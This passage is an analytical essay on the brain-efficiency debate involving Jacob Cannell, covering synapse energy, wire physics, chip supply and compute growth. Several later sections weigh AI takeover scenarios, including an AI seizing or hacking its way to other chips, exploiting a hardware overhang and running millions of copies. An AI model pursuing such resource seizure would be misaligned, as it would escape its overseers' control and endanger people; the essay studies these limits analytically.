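Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that average energy use depends mainly on the most precise ones because energy rises steeply with precision. His estimate would hold if a fair share of synapses worked at 8 bits, but the measurements he cites are around 5 bits.

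He also told Yudkowsky that synapses need 8 bits mainly for long-term storage. A weight has to accumulate many small, noisy adjustments. Artificial networks can use 4 bits or slightly fewer when they apply the weight to a signal, so a synapse could store its weight at 8 bits and still transmit at 4. Cannell's calculation, however, counts the energy needed for 8-bit precision every time a spike arrives.

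Neurons store transmitter in packets called vesicles, and as Carlsmith explains, each vesicle has only a certain probability of opening when a spike arrives. *Brain Efficiency* itself attributes a typical transmission to "a few" vesicles. A vesicle releases its thousands of molecules together or not at all, so they aren't the independent carriers the formula assumes. If three vesicles can open, the number that do ranges from zero to three, so one transmission can convey at most two bits, however many ions flow afterwards. The receiving neuron can recover more precision by averaging over many spikes, but each spike then does only a fraction of an 8-bit operation.

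A spike may not require a multiplication. It either arrives or it doesn't, so in the simplest model the synapse adds its weight to the voltage of the next neuron. Carlsmith counts that as one FLOP and guesses that 8 bits would be adequate. Cannell answers that the brain also encodes information in the timing of spikes, and that synapses have mechanisms for decoding it. Some synapses probably do. How much information a typical synapse extracts this way is a question for neuroscience, and the answer could raise or lower the minimum by orders of magnitude.

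A further objection is that the arithmetic (and so the energy) a computer needs to model a synapse doesn't measure the useful work the synapse does, and this would be true even if a synapse were exactly an 8-bit multiplier. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike so that a model doesn't leave out anything important, but some of that arithmetic would imitate chemistry that contributes nothing to thinking. He gives the example of someone multiplying two 32-bit numbers in their head, which takes the brain a great many spikes and a computer one FLOP. Counting each spike as a valuable operation would make the brain look efficient at something it does very badly.

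People didn't evolve to multiply large numbers, and brains surely waste less effort on seeing or walking. Still, Cannell's comparison can show at most that evolution built a good synapse. Whether thinking requires so many synaptic operations is a question about algorithms.

There is better evidence that evolution reduced energy use at the synapses themselves. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes an experiment on the synapse that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Larger currents would have transmitted more information, but the natural current gave the most information per unit of energy, as one would expect if natural selection had favoured lower energy use. Changing the size of the current would therefore make that synapse less efficient, but a device built on another principle might still do the same job with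 far less energy.

### Where the brain's energy goes

So far the comparison has assumed that synaptic operations use all of the brain's power, but most of it may go to moving signals around. In a 2021 energy audit of the human cortex, published in PNAS, Levy and Calvert found that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites this result as a reason for the brain to use few active neurons. At that ratio, eliminating the energy used for computation would reduce the combined total by less than 3 percent.

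Cannell had predicted that wiring and synaptic computation would use nearly the same amount of energy, to within an order of magnitude. The audit's ratio of 35 is about one and a half orders of magnitude, which counts against that prediction. But the audit supports his claim to Yudkowsky that wiring dominates energy use whatever synapses do.

Levy and Calvert's 35 to 1 ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends partly on what is counted as communication. According to *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, estimates for the mammalian cortex commonly find that synaptic transmission uses more energy than spikes. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* adds that most of the synaptic energy goes to reversing the flow of ions into the receiving neuron. One can count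 that flow as the last step of communicating a signal or the first step of computing with it, so these estimates don't necessarily contradict Levy and Calvert's.

Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated the energy that cells and synapses use per bit of information. Carlsmith gives their result as 10⁵ to 10⁸ kT, where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, though he is unsure exactly what they count as a bit. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is 0.69 kT. By this estimate, the brain uses five to eight orders of magnitude more energy per bit than the limit, which supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument. Again, the comparison doesn't show how much of the excess a conventional machine could avoid.

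Computer chips also use much of their energy on communication. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules and a nanojoule 10⁻⁹). If moving information is the main use of energy in both brains and chips, Cannell's case depends more on his physics of wires than of synapses.

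### A wire as a chain of tiles

Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, the approximate wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy. To send a bit, each tile copies it from the tile before. Noise gets in at every copy, and the wire has to dissipate energy to remove it. Each tile therefore pays the minimum for one bit, between 0.1 electronvolts for poor reliability and 1 electronvolt for good:

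energy per bit ≈ (0.1 to 1 eV) × length / 1 nm

This comes to about 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell found that real chips fall in the same range, and took the match as strong support for the model. For the brain, he multiplied these figures by a total wiring length of about a billion metres and an average of 10 bits a second, which gave 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for unreliable ones. He says estimates of the power the brain actually uses for such signals are within about an order of magnitude of these results.

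Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, replied in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He starts from the fact that thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move a bit. For example, all the digital data on Earth travels around the sun each year using roughly no energy. A wire could still waste energy for some other reason, but Byrnes argues that Cannell gives the wrong reason.

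Suppose the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire, a typical length on a chip, rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The change travels at a good fraction of the speed of light and reaches the far end in about a picosecond, a hundredth of the time the voltage takes to rise. For practical purposes, the whole wire rises together. Neighbouring tiles therefore never hold different bits, so no tile has an old bit to erase and the Landauer limit does not apply.

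In Byrnes's account, chips lose energy because a wire and the metal around it form a capacitor, which stores charge. Each time the wire switches, the chip fills or empties the capacitor and loses energy CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. A new bit differs from the previous one about half the time, so the average loss per bit is

energy per bit ≈ ½ CV²

Byrnes assumes a capacitance per unit length of ten times the electric constant (8.9 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre) and a voltage of 0.5 volts. This gives 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. A commenter supplied measured values for Intel chips that would raise the figure to about 19 femtojoules.

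So ordinary circuit theory predicts the same range as the tile model, and the agreement with real chips that impressed Cannell isn't evidence for one over the other. The two differ on what would happen if the voltage changed. In Byrnes's formula, cutting the voltage to a tenth cuts the loss to a hundredth. He estimates that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise on a chip's wires. Chips use 500 millivolts because ordinary transistors need roughly that much to switch on and off reliably. At 0.7 millivolts, the loss in a wire would be nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

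Nobody knows how to build such a chip in quantity. It would need a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a new kind of switch that responds to a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, including mechanical switches that carry many electron charges at once and transistors based on quantum tunnelling. A few have worked in laboratories, and IBM seems to have abandoned one of them. Byrnes writes that he is "not particularly holding [his] breath", and he claims only that the obstacles are in engineering, as they were for reversible computers.

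Commenters also traced the tile model to papers by Cavin, Zhirnov and colleagues about processors packed as densely as possible, in which wires are hardly longer than the switches they connect. In these processors, the energy per tile is used to copy one switch's output to about four others. According to one commenter, the same researchers use the capacitor formula for longer wires, as Byrnes does.

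Cannell answered that he regretted using the word "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off between size and energy. A larger physical signal can be much more energy-efficient, but the wires then take up more room. By his figures, the thinnest axons use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and those insulated with myelin use about 5, which he considers similar to copper wires. Evolution and engineers had reached nearly the same energies with quite different materials, and he took that as evidence of a hard limit on wires of a given size.

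The convergence between brains and chips may come from their switches rather than from a limit on wires. A chip's wires carry far more voltage than they need because the switches at the ends require it. Neurons may be similar, since a spike has to be large enough to open the channels in the membrane. If so, brains and chips use similar amounts of energy because their switches have similar requirements, and a better switch would let both use less.

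The tile model describes axons better than it describes copper wire. A voltage simply spreads down a metal wire, but each stretch of an axon's membrane opens its own channels, regenerates the signal and pumps the ions back, so the axon uses energy again for every stretch. A machine needn't work this way. But insulated axons, at 5 femtojoules, are still below the 10 femtojoules that Cannell's model gave as the minimum.

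### The coaxial cable

The forum user spxtr tested the supposed minimum against a product one can buy, a rigid coaxial cable. If one feeds 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz into 100 metres of it, spxtr calculated, 94 milliwatts come out and the other 906 turn into heat. (The manufacturer's attenuation figure actually gives 81 milliwatts, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The Shannon–Hartley theorem states the most information a noisy channel can carry:

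capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Thermal noise in the cable at 100 °C, over a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz, has a power of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. The received signal is 3.7 billion times stronger. The logarithm is about 32, so the capacity is about 160 gigabits a second. Dividing the heat by the capacity and the length gives

0.906 W / (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits/s × 100,000 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

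This is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. A weaker signal would produce even less heat per bit, because heat falls in proportion to the signal's power while capacity falls much more slowly.

Cannell had said in the debate that he would immediately change his mind if someone found a conventional wire measured at confidently less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The cable's 160 gigabits a second is a theoretical capacity, and real equipment sends less. But with the same heat loss, the cable uses less than 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at any rate above 0.9 gigabits a second, and less than 2 at any rate above 4.5. Even the higher of these rates is under 3 percent of the theoretical capacity, so the missing measurement is a small gap in the case.

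The cable rules out an energy minimum that applies to every ordinary wire. Cannell's weaker claim about size still holds, because the cable is far thicker than an axon and a brain wired with it wouldn't fit in a skull. But a data centre has more room, so a designer who can accept bulkier wiring over the longer distances isn't bound by the energy limits of a thin axon. Since communication uses most of the brain's energy, wiring is where a machine could save the most.

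### The contest and its organiser

Much of this argument took place because Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking *Brain Efficiency*. It had impressed him, and he was puzzled that so few people discussed it. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* he explained that he couldn't assess the physics himself. He would judge entries by whether they engaged seriously with Cannell's technical claims and moved the debate forward, not by who was right. Arguments about takeoff didn't count.

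He announced the results in July 2023, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, after more than a hundred comments. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil each received $150. Erdil won for pressing both sides to say exactly where they disagreed, and for being the first to suggest calculating the heat loss of a real cable. Cannell contributed part of the prize money himself.

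Given those rules, the awards don't show whose physics is correct. The organiser's change of mind is slightly better evidence, because he had started out on Cannell's side and had given a talk on his views. By the end he was "much more skeptical". He hadn't realised how far Cannell's views departed from established academic physics, and he thought the tile model was "likely invalid", or at least needed to be stated much more explicitly and peer reviewed. He still found many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible and important.

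## What a machine gains from more power, more speed and more chips

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* summarises Cannell's claim as one about "practical 10W computers", roughly that nobody can build one much better than a brain. Even if that is true, an animal has to feed its brain and carry it around, while a data centre has neither problem, and its owner can buy a million times as much power if the results are worth the money. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* compared the brain to a bird, which flies a long way per calorie. A jet burns far more energy, but its fuel is cheap and it gets from New York to London sooner.

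What the extra power buys depends on whether one spends it on speed, on memory or on more machines.

### Speed and memory

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Chips switch about a billion times a second, and signals in their wires travel at around half the speed of light, so chips are about a million times faster in both respects. Cannell thinks the brain is slow because speed takes energy. He estimates that even a digital circuit running at a neuron's very low voltage could switch millions of times a second.

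Cannell imagines an artificial brain with 10¹⁴ artificial synapses, each as efficient as a real one. Its power rises in step with its speed:

| Clock rate | Power | Time needed for a year of human thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz (the brain's) | 10 W | 1 year |
| 1 MHz | 10 kW | 8.8 hours |
| 1 GHz | 10 MW | 32 seconds |

The energy per thought is the same in every row. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour's worth of human thinking costs a tenth of a cent in electricity, whether the machine takes an hour or a few milliseconds to do it. So if someone could build this machine, the brain's efficiency would not stop them from running it a thousand times faster than a person.

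With only 10 watts to spend, a designer has to choose. Cannell's figures amount to

memory × number of times a second the machine reads it ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes per second

The designer can have 10¹⁴ bytes of memory and read all of it about once a second, as the brain does, or 100 megabytes and read all of it a million times a second. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better because a learner has to store what it has observed. He estimates that a person takes in a million bits a second for a billion seconds (32 years), or 10¹⁵ bits, and that the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits too. He doubts that this is a coincidence, but it could easily be one, since a good learner keeps the patterns and forgets most of the details. Still, he is surely right that a mind with 100 megabytes couldn't know very much, however fast it was.

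Speed can sometimes replace memory. One commenter gave the example of a program that computes a sine. If it must answer within two clock cycles, it needs a giant table of stored answers, but with 200 cycles it can work the answer out without a table. Brains are too slow for methods that need thousands of steps in a row, so evolution would never have found such methods. Cannell replied that fetching data from distant memory uses energy, which usually favours many slow processors that each sit next to their own data. The commenter suggested attaching a small fast processor to a big parallel one. An AI that can write and run ordinary programs already has something like this.

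### Why more chips mean more copies

Cannell estimates that a single graphics processor (GPU) of 2021 could perform about as many operations a second as a brain, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. But it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the weights of a brain-sized network. A developer would need about 1,000 GPUs to store one such network, and together those GPUs could perform about 1,000 times as many operations a second as one brain.

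Using that surplus to run the network 1,000 times faster is difficult because a GPU does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory.

In an artificial neural network, the weights between two layers of N neurons form an N×N matrix, and the activity of the first layer forms a vector of N numbers. The chip multiplies the matrix by the vector, which takes about 2N² operations and requires fetching N² weights. It therefore performs only one or two operations per number fetched, however large N is.

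If N copies of the network run side by side, each processing something different, their activities form a second N×N matrix. Multiplying the two matrices takes about 2N³ operations, but the chip moves only 3N² numbers, since it reads two matrices and writes one. Each weight is fetched once and used by every copy, so the chip performs about N operations per number moved.

| N = 10,000 | Operations | Numbers moved | Operations per number |
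|---|---|---|---|
| One copy (matrix × vector) | 2 × 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 2 |
| 10,000 copies (matrix × matrix) | 2 × 10¹² | 3 × 10⁸ | 6,700 |

Cannell estimates that a GPU can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to move one number. A GPU running a single copy of a mind would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for weights. Each further copy adds two operations per weight, so the chip isn't fully busy until it runs about 500 copies, and until then each added copy barely slows the others. This is why Cannell expects 1,000 GPUs to give a developer about 1,000 copies of one mind at roughly human speed.

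Sharing the weights also saves energy. Cannell calculates that moving a brain's worth of weights (10¹⁵ bits) across the 3 centimetres between a GPU's memory and its processor takes about 3 kilojoules. Doing this 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, or 300 watts per copy if 1,000 copies share each transfer. The brain avoids this transfer by storing each weight in the synapse that uses it.

Newer chips have more computing power, memory and memory bandwidth, in much the same proportions. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 3.35 terabytes a second. The B300, which by early 2026 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, does a little over twice as many operations a second and has 288 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 8 terabytes a second. Both chips do roughly 600 operations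 for each byte they read from memory. About 350 B300s could store 10¹⁴ bytes of weights, but reading all those weights 100 times a second would take about 1,250 chips, so Cannell's figure of a thousand chips per brain-sized network is still a fair estimate.

Cannell told another commenter that a million chips would run 1,000 brain-sized networks, with a million copies in all, rather than make one mind 1,000 times faster. His claim doesn't quite follow from the memory arithmetic. If a developer spread one network over 1,000 times as many chips, each chip would hold a thousandth as many weights and could read them 1,000 times as often. The chips would then have to exchange results every hundred-thousandth of a second, and the links between them would probably limit the speed. A developer willing to pay for very good links could therefore speed up a single network somewhat, though this would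 be much harder than running more copies.

Cannell says that 1,000 copies of a learner running in parallel gain experience almost as fast as one learner sped up a thousandfold. He estimates that GPT-4 took in more than 100 human lifetimes of data in about three months, some 10,000 times the human pace. Copies help less with a long argument in which every step depends on the one before. A developer who buys more chips therefore gets something closer to many researchers working in parallel than to one very fast researcher.

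Cannell concludes in *Brain Efficiency* that even a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. That may be true, but the comparison is between two machines, and an artificial brain running at 1 megahertz would still think 1,000 times faster than the people supervising it.

### Heat and size

Cannell estimates that the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than its synapses and wiring strictly require. He thinks it has stayed large partly because a smaller brain would overheat. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), so the temperature at which a brain radiates away all its heat is

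T = (power per square metre / σ)^¼

He spreads the brain's 10 watts over 0.01 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre, and calculates a temperature of about 100 °C. A brain a tenth as wide using the same power would have a hundredth of the surface area and reach about 907 °C.

The area he uses is too small. A sphere holding the brain's 1,000 cubic centimetres has a surface of 0.048 square metres, and in a room at 27 °C it would settle at about 56 °C. Shrunk to a tenth of its width, it would reach about 500 °C, so his conclusion still holds with the correct area.

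But one commenter pointed out that neither brains nor chips lose much heat by radiation. Blood carries the brain's heat to the skin, and fans or liquids carry away a chip's. Another commenter added that a moving coolant can carry heat from a small computing part to a large surface that sheds it. By Cannell's figures, GPUs already give off nearly a million watts per square metre, 1,000 times his figure for the brain. He calculates the same power density for a brain-sized machine running at 1 megahertz, so ordinary chip cooling could roughly cope with a thousandfold speed-up.

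At 1 gigahertz the machine would give off 10 megawatts of heat. A third commenter imagined cooling the machine with water flowing at 100 metres a second through branching pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, entering at 0 °C and leaving at 100 °C. This would remove about 400 megawatts. Forcing water through fine pipes at that speed would take enormous pressure, but removing 10 megawatts needs a flow of only 2.4 metres a second.

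A machine in a data centre can be larger than a skull, and the time signals take to cross it limits its size. At half the speed of light, a signal travels 15 centimetres in one cycle at 1 gigahertz and 150 metres in one cycle at 1 megahertz. So an artificial brain running 1,000 times faster than a human one could fill a building and still send a signal across it within one cycle, much as the human brain's fastest axons carry a signal 10 centimetres in one cycle. Longer wires use more energy, but a building has room for thicker, more efficient ones.

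Heat does constrain present chips, though less directly. Cannell notes that designers have to keep a GPU flat to cool it, which leaves most of the memory off to one side. If engineers make every feature D times smaller, they can fit D² times as many transistors but only D times as many wires leading off the edge, so the memory bottleneck tends to get worse with each generation. This is a better reason to take cooling seriously than the temperature of a shrunken brain.

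### Building bigger

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, commented under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that even if Cannell is right about efficiency, a superintelligence will "just make a brain the size of a factory" and outcompete humanity with it. People spend only a tiny fraction of the energy they produce on running their brains, so he didn't see why computing per watt or per cubic centimetre should matter much.

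Byrnes made a similar point with a sum about wages. Take a machine as able as a person that uses 1,000 times the power of a 20-watt brain:

20 W × 1,000 = 20 kW

20 kW × $0.10 per kWh = $2 an hour

Byrnes originally claimed that electricity for a machine using 10,000 times the brain's power would cost less than the minimum wage, which was $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts, where he lives. That was true for the 12 watts he had assumed for the brain, but after a reader questioned the figure, he changed the multiple to 1,000 to be safe. If the brain uses 20 watts, a machine doing the same work could use about 7,100 times as much power before its electricity cost more than the minimum wage.

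Byrnes also considered building more brains without improving their efficiency. An AI that had mastered synthetic biology could grow warehouses full of brains, each too big for a skull and cooled by liquid at 1 °C. Cannell objected that these brains would take too long to train, and that silicon's whole advantage is speed.

Cannell largely accepted the point about wages, but he observed that the whole world produces less than 5 terawatts, which would run only 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. That limit isn't very comforting, because a machine can work all 168 hours of the week, so 250 million of them would do the work of about a billion people with full-time jobs. By Cannell's own estimate of 1 kilowatt per copy, the same power would run 5 billion copies.

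Cannell also argued that chips are in much shorter supply than power. Habryka had written that the output of a single power station would probably run something capable of disempowering humanity. Cannell replied that a typical station produces 1 gigawatt, enough for a data centre of about a million GPUs, but that in 2023 Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year. He said such a data centre would cost over $100 billion, and Nvidia would first have to grow about tenfold. Habryka agreed about the chips and asked why, in that case, Cannell had written about energy.

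The cost of renting chips supports Cannell's argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, said that $2,000 a year to run an artificial worker was nothing. Cannell replied that renting the GPUs would bring the cost to about $20,000 a year. The electricity for a 1-kilowatt machine costs about $880 a year at Byrnes's price, or 4 percent of that rent. Cannell thought that at $20,000 a year such a machine would have little or no advantage over low-paid workers and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. He expected the rent to rise sharply if AGI arrived, until factories could make more chips.

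Cannell accepts that energy isn't an especially tight constraint on the first AGI, but he thinks it is one on a superintelligence, which he defines as having more intelligence than all of humanity. At 1 kilowatt per brain-equivalent, matching 8 billion people would take 8 terawatts, more than the world's electricity output. At the brain's own 10 watts, it would take only 80 gigawatts. The power limit Cannell describes therefore results from the inefficiency of today's chips, and it largely wouldn't apply to a machine as efficient as a brain.

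A larger mind needs more training data as well as more weights, so under the usual scaling rules a network 10,000 times larger takes about 100 million times as much computing to train. Running more copies of an existing mind needs no new training, which is another reason to expect developers to use additional chips that way.

### What the chips of 2026 could run

Cannell estimated that the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2021 equalled about 5 million brains. When Byrnes later cited that number, Cannell didn't recognise it, and said that one brain needed well over one GPU. Byrnes supposed that memory was the main constraint and cut the number to about 5,000. Cannell then explained that he had based the 5 million only on total computing power. Both figures can be right, because chips that hold 5,000 different brain-sized networks can run 1,000 copies of each, or 5 million in total. Byrnes thought 5,000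 was plenty for a takeover, since Hitler and Stalin had one brain each. But they also had millions of followers, so their careers are weak evidence of how much computing a takeover needs.

The number of chips has grown enormously since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform (*AI Chip Sales*). Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running.

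The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power. That figure covers only the chips, and Epoch AI says a data centre typically draws about twice as much, so the total is roughly 20 gigawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's disclosed capacity at the end of 2025 gives a similar figure. Epoch AI converts its 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each.

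Sixteen million H100s perform about 3.2 × 10²² operations a second. How many brains that equals depends heavily on what one thinks a brain needs:

| Assumed needs of one brain-equivalent | Number the running chips could support |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations a second (Cannell's lower figure) | 320 million |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second (his higher figure) | 32 million |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second (the top of Carlsmith's range for modelling neurons) | 320,000 |
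| 20 kilowatts (Byrnes's example) | 1 million |
| Its own 10¹⁴ bytes of chip memory, shared with no copies | 13,000 |

These counts may mean very little. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* argued that FLOP/s and synaptic operations are "fundamentally incomparable", because FLOP/s is a precise engineering measure of a whole system's performance. Epoch AI also warns that chips often perform below their specifications, and nobody has yet got the work of 32 million people out of the world's AI chips. That would fit Cannell's 2022 claim that the obstacle to AGI was algorithms, and that about 1,000 GPUs would be enough for anyone who had better ones. If he is right, the hardware for a very large population of artificial workers already exists.

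His growth forecast has also held up well. In 2022 he expected GPUs to overtake all human brains combined in about a decade if output tripled every year. At 10¹⁵ operations per brain, 8 billion brains have 250 times the computing power that was running at the end of 2025. If that total keeps tripling every year, it will match the brains around the end of 2030.

### Chips, electricity and money

The data centre that Cannell thought out of reach in 2023 is no longer remarkable. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65 percent of the 4.5 million total. According to Epoch AI, xAI plans to expand one site in Memphis to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

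*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives the growth rate since 2022 as 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. The time needed to grow tenfold is

ln 10 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.9 years

and the range runs from 1.6 to 2.3 years. One company can grow faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes 20 months.

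The world will run out of chips well before it runs out of electricity to power them. Twenty gigawatts is 0.4 percent of Cannell's 5 terawatts, so ten times as many of today's chips would need 4 percent and 100 times as many would need 40 percent. More efficient chips would lower those shares. But power stations take years to build, so a company can still run short of electricity at a particular site.

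Money may become the tighter limit within a few years. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the industry because they started with only 15 to 20 percent of the running chips. Once they have most of them, their growth will depend on how many new chips the world makes. To keep quadrupling after that, spending would have to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise the next tenfold increase will take longer than two years.

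To grow quickly, an AI might try to take over existing chips. At the end of 2025, an AI that already used all of OpenAI's share could have grown only about ninefold by seizing every other AI chip in operation, while one that needed only 1,000 chips could have grown 16,000-fold. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" when there is more computing power than a new kind of AI needs, so that its owner can scale it up at once. Cannell, who runs a marketplace for renting GPUs, thinks it largely unrealistic that an AI could rent or hack its way to even ten times as many chips. Other customers are already using most of them, and the current shortage supports his view. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30 percent in 2026.

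An AI that already needs a large share of the world's chips can expand its hardware only about tenfold every two years. As Cannell says, this rules out a takeoff within days that depends on buying or building more chips. But this argument doesn't depend on the brain being efficient, because factories would take just as long to make the chips if brains were a million times less efficient than physics allows.

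## How the end of chip improvement affects timelines and takeoff

An AI that can't get more chips quickly would gain just as much from better ones. Cannell thinks little room for improvement will be left by the time AGI arrives. One reason he gave Kokotajlo is that an AGI is worth running only if it outcompetes people economically, so it can't use 10,000 times as much energy as a brain. If the brain is at the limit of energy efficiency, chips must therefore come within four orders of magnitude of that limit before AGI is worth running. This only loosely restricts the remaining improvement, since chips could still be up to four orders of magnitude from the limit when AGI arrives.

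How long better chips could go on driving a takeoff is a matter of division:

years of improvement = orders of magnitude left / orders of magnitude gained per year

In *Brain Efficiency* Cannell allows about two decades for six orders of magnitude of improvement, which means doubling every year. Measured progress is slower, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives two inconsistent rates, 40 percent a year (which doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years) and a doubling every 2.7 years. According to the same overview, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, which is 32 percent a year. Performance per dollar has risen faster, by about 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025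 (Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 36 to 66 percent).

| Rate of improvement | One order of magnitude | Two | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year (Cannell's two decades) | 3.3 years | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| 49% a year (performance per dollar) | 5.8 years | 12 years | 35 years |
| 40% a year (energy efficiency) | 6.8 years | 14 years | 41 years |
| Doubling every 2.7 years | 9 years | 18 years | 54 years |

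These are lengths of time, and a longer one doesn't mean a faster takeoff. At a fixed rate, chips with six orders of magnitude of improvement left would improve steadily for decades. Cannell worries about that case because AI might raise the rate. Suppose AI researchers fit a century of improvement at 40 percent a year into a single year. Chips would then become a million times better in five months if six orders of magnitude were left, or a hundred times better in seven weeks if only two were. So a shortage of headroom limits how much chips can improve during a takeoff, but does little to limit how quickly they improve. The speed depends on how long it takes to design and manufacture chips.

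### What is left in ordinary chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building logic out of complementary pairs of silicon transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it can get. All three worked at Epoch AI, and Erdil is the same Ege Erdil who won a share of the prize for checking Cannell's physics. They added up the energy that a chip loses in its transistors and in its wires:

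energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one 4-bit operation. Each of these transistors has one wire to charge. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, and V is the voltage.

| Quantity | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules (0.2 to 6 eV) | the Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
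| N | 30 to 3,000 | a minimal 4-bit multiplier, with more or less control circuitry around it |
| C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | today's value, and a tenfold improvement on it |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | about five times the spacing of future transistors |
| V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | the least that looks practical, and an industry forecast |

Cannell's 1 electronvolt per bit is within the first range. The last row excludes the millivolt wires that Byrnes described, which would need a new kind of switch. At the middle value of every range, the switches and the wires each lose about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

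Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. To compare this with Nvidia's H100, they divided by 16, because the circuit for a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². They estimated a 50% chance that progress will stop before chips close that gap.

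The conversion to 16 bits makes present chips look somewhat closer to the limit than they are. According to Epoch AI, halving the precision usually only doubles a real chip's speed. A chip with the H100's efficiency at 16 bits would therefore do about 5.6 × 10¹² operations per joule at 4 bits, leaving an 840-fold gap. Either way, ordinary chips could still become two to three orders of magnitude more efficient.

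Cannell thought GPUs of 2021 were one to two orders of magnitude from their limits, which is close to Epoch AI's view. But in a footnote he also cites a model by Cavin and colleagues in which a GPU at the end of Moore's law has 100 times as many transistors as one of 2021 and is only about three times more energy-efficient. The B200 already improves on the A100 by about that much. The two measures differ because Nvidia can also get more arithmetic out of each transistor, which means chips can keep improving after transistors reach their limit.

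If chip efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a 207-fold improvement on the H100 of 2022 would take until about 2038. If efficiency doubles only every 2.7 years, it would take until about 2043. On the faster schedule, ordinary chips would still have a 14-fold improvement ahead of them if AGI arrived in 2030, which is close to what Cannell predicts. Progress could slow before then. Chip designers got part of their past gains by moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

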